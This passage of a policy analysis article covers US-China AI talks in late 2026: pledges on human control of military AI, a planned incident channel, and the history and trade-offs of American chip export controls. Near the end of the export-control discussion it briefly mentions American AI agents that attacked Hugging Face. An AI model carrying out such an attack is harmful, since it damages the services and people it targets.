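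These are very different promises. The first would cover a drone choosing one truck to hit. A general could satisfy the second by approving an invasion and leaving every strike in it to machines. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report on the announcement, asks which of these the Americans meant. Neither promise deals with an officer who has three seconds to approve what a machine recommends, and who is therefore involved but may not be making a judgment.

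In November 2024, Biden and Xi had agreed to a narrower promise, that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That promise is easier to apply because it's clear what counts as a nuclear weapon and decisions to use one are rare. Bessent's version covers far more of what armies do, and other countries would find it nearly impossible to check, since a satellite photo of a missile launcher doesn't show whether a person or a program gave the order.

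A promise that nobody can check may still have some value. Commanders have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons, so the promise is easy for them to keep as long as they have time to think. They would come under pressure to break it in a war if the other side's machines were reacting faster than their own officers.

It is also unclear whether China made this promise. Xinhua's account mentions human control of AI but not armed forces, and by 20 November the United States had published no account of the meeting. Xinhua also left out the chip dispute, so its omission of armed forces isn't a denial. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work or who would monitor it.

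### Agreements, claims and results

The public record supports fewer agreements than the speeches suggest.

| Subject | What both governments announced | What only one has claimed | Results by late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI | Talks on risks and benefits, with another round in November | US: the two sides will exchange testing methods | A first session in September, and a discussion between the leaders in Shenzhen |
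| Incident channel | They will set one up | None | Scope and operation still unclear |
| "Super intelligence" | Nothing | US: both leaders agreed to use the term | China still writes "AI" |
| Misuse of AI | Nothing specific | China: the leaders agreed to prevent it together | No published measures |
| Military decisions | Nothing | US: humans must take part in major operations | No published rules or checks |

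The incident channel is the firmest item, because both governments announced it in almost the same words. In September they promised to establish it, but The Straits Times reported in November that they had agreed "in principle to explore" it. The trade talks moved faster, and the new Board of Trade, set up to manage tariffs, held its first meeting on 13 November.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents. By that standard, the AI talks had achieved little by late November. They depended on a good relationship between two leaders, one of whom leaves office in January 2029.

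Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the Group of 20 (G20) summit near Miami. TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026) gives the summit dates as 14 and 15 December. The United States, as host, has already asked the G20 not to govern AI. Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) reports that in September the G20's innovation ministers, with China represented, issued a statement on emerging technologies that supported innovation and worker training. A working incident channel is therefore a more realistic result for the Miami summit than any limit on AI.

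### How the chip controls developed

Export controls are the clearest example of the United States treating AI as an asset to keep from China. They are also a good test of whether a country can keep AI from a rival and reduce a shared risk at the same time.

In October 2022 the Biden administration required licences for exports to China of the most powerful AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100, and of equipment for making advanced chips. Whether a chip needed a licence depended partly on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly but could calculate almost as fast. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

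In October 2023 the administration closed this gap by judging chips mainly on their "total processing performance", which is how many trillion operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Chips that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence, which China could rarely get. Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and so scores about 2,400.

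Trump has both tightened and loosened controls on chip exports to China. In April 2025 his government restricted even the H20, and in July it reversed that decision. In December he said Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 performs about 989 trillion of these operations a second and scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2023 threshold. In November 2026 it was still, according to Bessent, the best chip China could buy with a licence, while the new rules made better ones harder to rent.

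Charging for access is inconsistent with the claim that these chips are too dangerous for China to have. It is more consistent with a plan to earn money from chips one step behind the best while keeping the best in the United States. That plan may protect the American lead, but it has little to do with AI safety.

### Do the controls buy time for safety?

If chip controls lengthen the American lead, they also allow more time for the safety work that Aschenbrenner wanted. In November, Bessent said that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks.

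How much time a chip advantage buys depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose the United States has ten times China's computing power, and that the computing power behind each country's best models grows fourfold a year. Suppose also that better algorithms triple what each chip can do every year and reach both countries at once. Both countries' effective computing power then grows twelvefold a year, and China is behind by

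log 10 / log 12 ≈ 0.93 years,

or about 11 months. Now suppose that automated researchers make algorithms 100,000 times as efficient in a year, as Aschenbrenner expected. The growth rate becomes 400,000-fold a year, and the same tenfold advantage in chips is worth only about nine weeks.

If algorithms spread freely, chip controls give developers the least extra time when they would need it most. Advocates of controls can reply that algorithms wouldn't spread freely, because automated researchers also need chips, and China would have fewer. That reply holds as long as China can't steal the results, and Kratsios's complaint about industrial-scale theft suggests that the White House isn't sure of this. Chip controls therefore need to be paired with strong security around models.

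American companies would also have to spend the time on safety instead of racing one another, and Trump has been reluctant to add guardrails that might make them do so. If they kept racing, the controls would only put China further behind. That would help if the main danger were a Chinese model, but it would do little about American AI, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### Do they push China away?

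Chinese commentators argue that the main effect of American controls is that China learns to do without American chips, and Asia Times describes a consensus among them that further curbs will speed up self-sufficiency. Bessent gave this argument some support when he said that China was ordering few H200s while it built its own "chip stack". Chinese customers had not returned even after the United States offered better chips.

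His remark can support either side. If China turns down chips it is free to buy, it is seeking self-reliance for its own reasons, and lifting the controls wouldn't stop it. China set up its first national fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls. Bessent also thinks China is "probably many years behind". If he is right, the controls still slow China down today, even if they encourage it to catch up later. Most likely the controls sped up a policy China already had. They also showed Chinese companies that Washington could cut off their suppliers, and selling them the H200 doesn't remove that concern.

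The harm to safety could appear later, if the two countries ever want to limit AI together. Inspectors under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would have to track new chips, and a separate Chinese chip industry would add factories they could enter only with China's permission. The November rules on rented computing power have a similar drawback. When a Chinese company rents chips in another country, the data centre's operator knows who the customer is and how much computing it uses, and can cut off its access. If the company switches to Huawei's chips in China, foreigners can no longer monitor it.

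Supporters of the rules reasonably reply that an operator may not know what a customer is training, and that the model could end up helping China's armed forces anyway. But Washington could have required operators to identify large customers and report very large training runs, whatever the customer's country. Such a rule would keep fewer chips from China than a ban, but it would give governments information about dangerous projects everywhere.

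The other drawback is distrust, for which the evidence is mixed. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes an analyst who wanted Washington to address the "negative factors" it had introduced. Yet the presidents met as planned. China can also retaliate outside AI, for example by limiting exports of gallium and germanium, metals used in electronics. A trade truce was due to run until 10 January 2027, and an analyst at the International Crisis Group expected Democrats in the new Congress to press for stricter chip controls.

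The Cold War suggests that rivals can restrict trade and still reach agreements on weapons. From 1949 the United States and its allies limited exports of advanced technology, including computers, to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. They kept those limits while Washington and Moscow negotiated the arms treaties of the 1970s. But those treaties limited missiles, which the United States had no intention of selling. With AI, the United States restricts exports of chips, and a future treaty would probably have to count those chips, so export controls and arms control are harder to separate.

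Export controls could serve both purposes if China had some way to earn relief from them. The United States could follow the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty by offering more chips to Chinese data-centre operators that let inspectors check what they were training. The official reason for the present controls is that advanced chips would strengthen China's armed forces and its AI. That reason would remain even if China adopted every safety measure that Bessent hopes to discuss.
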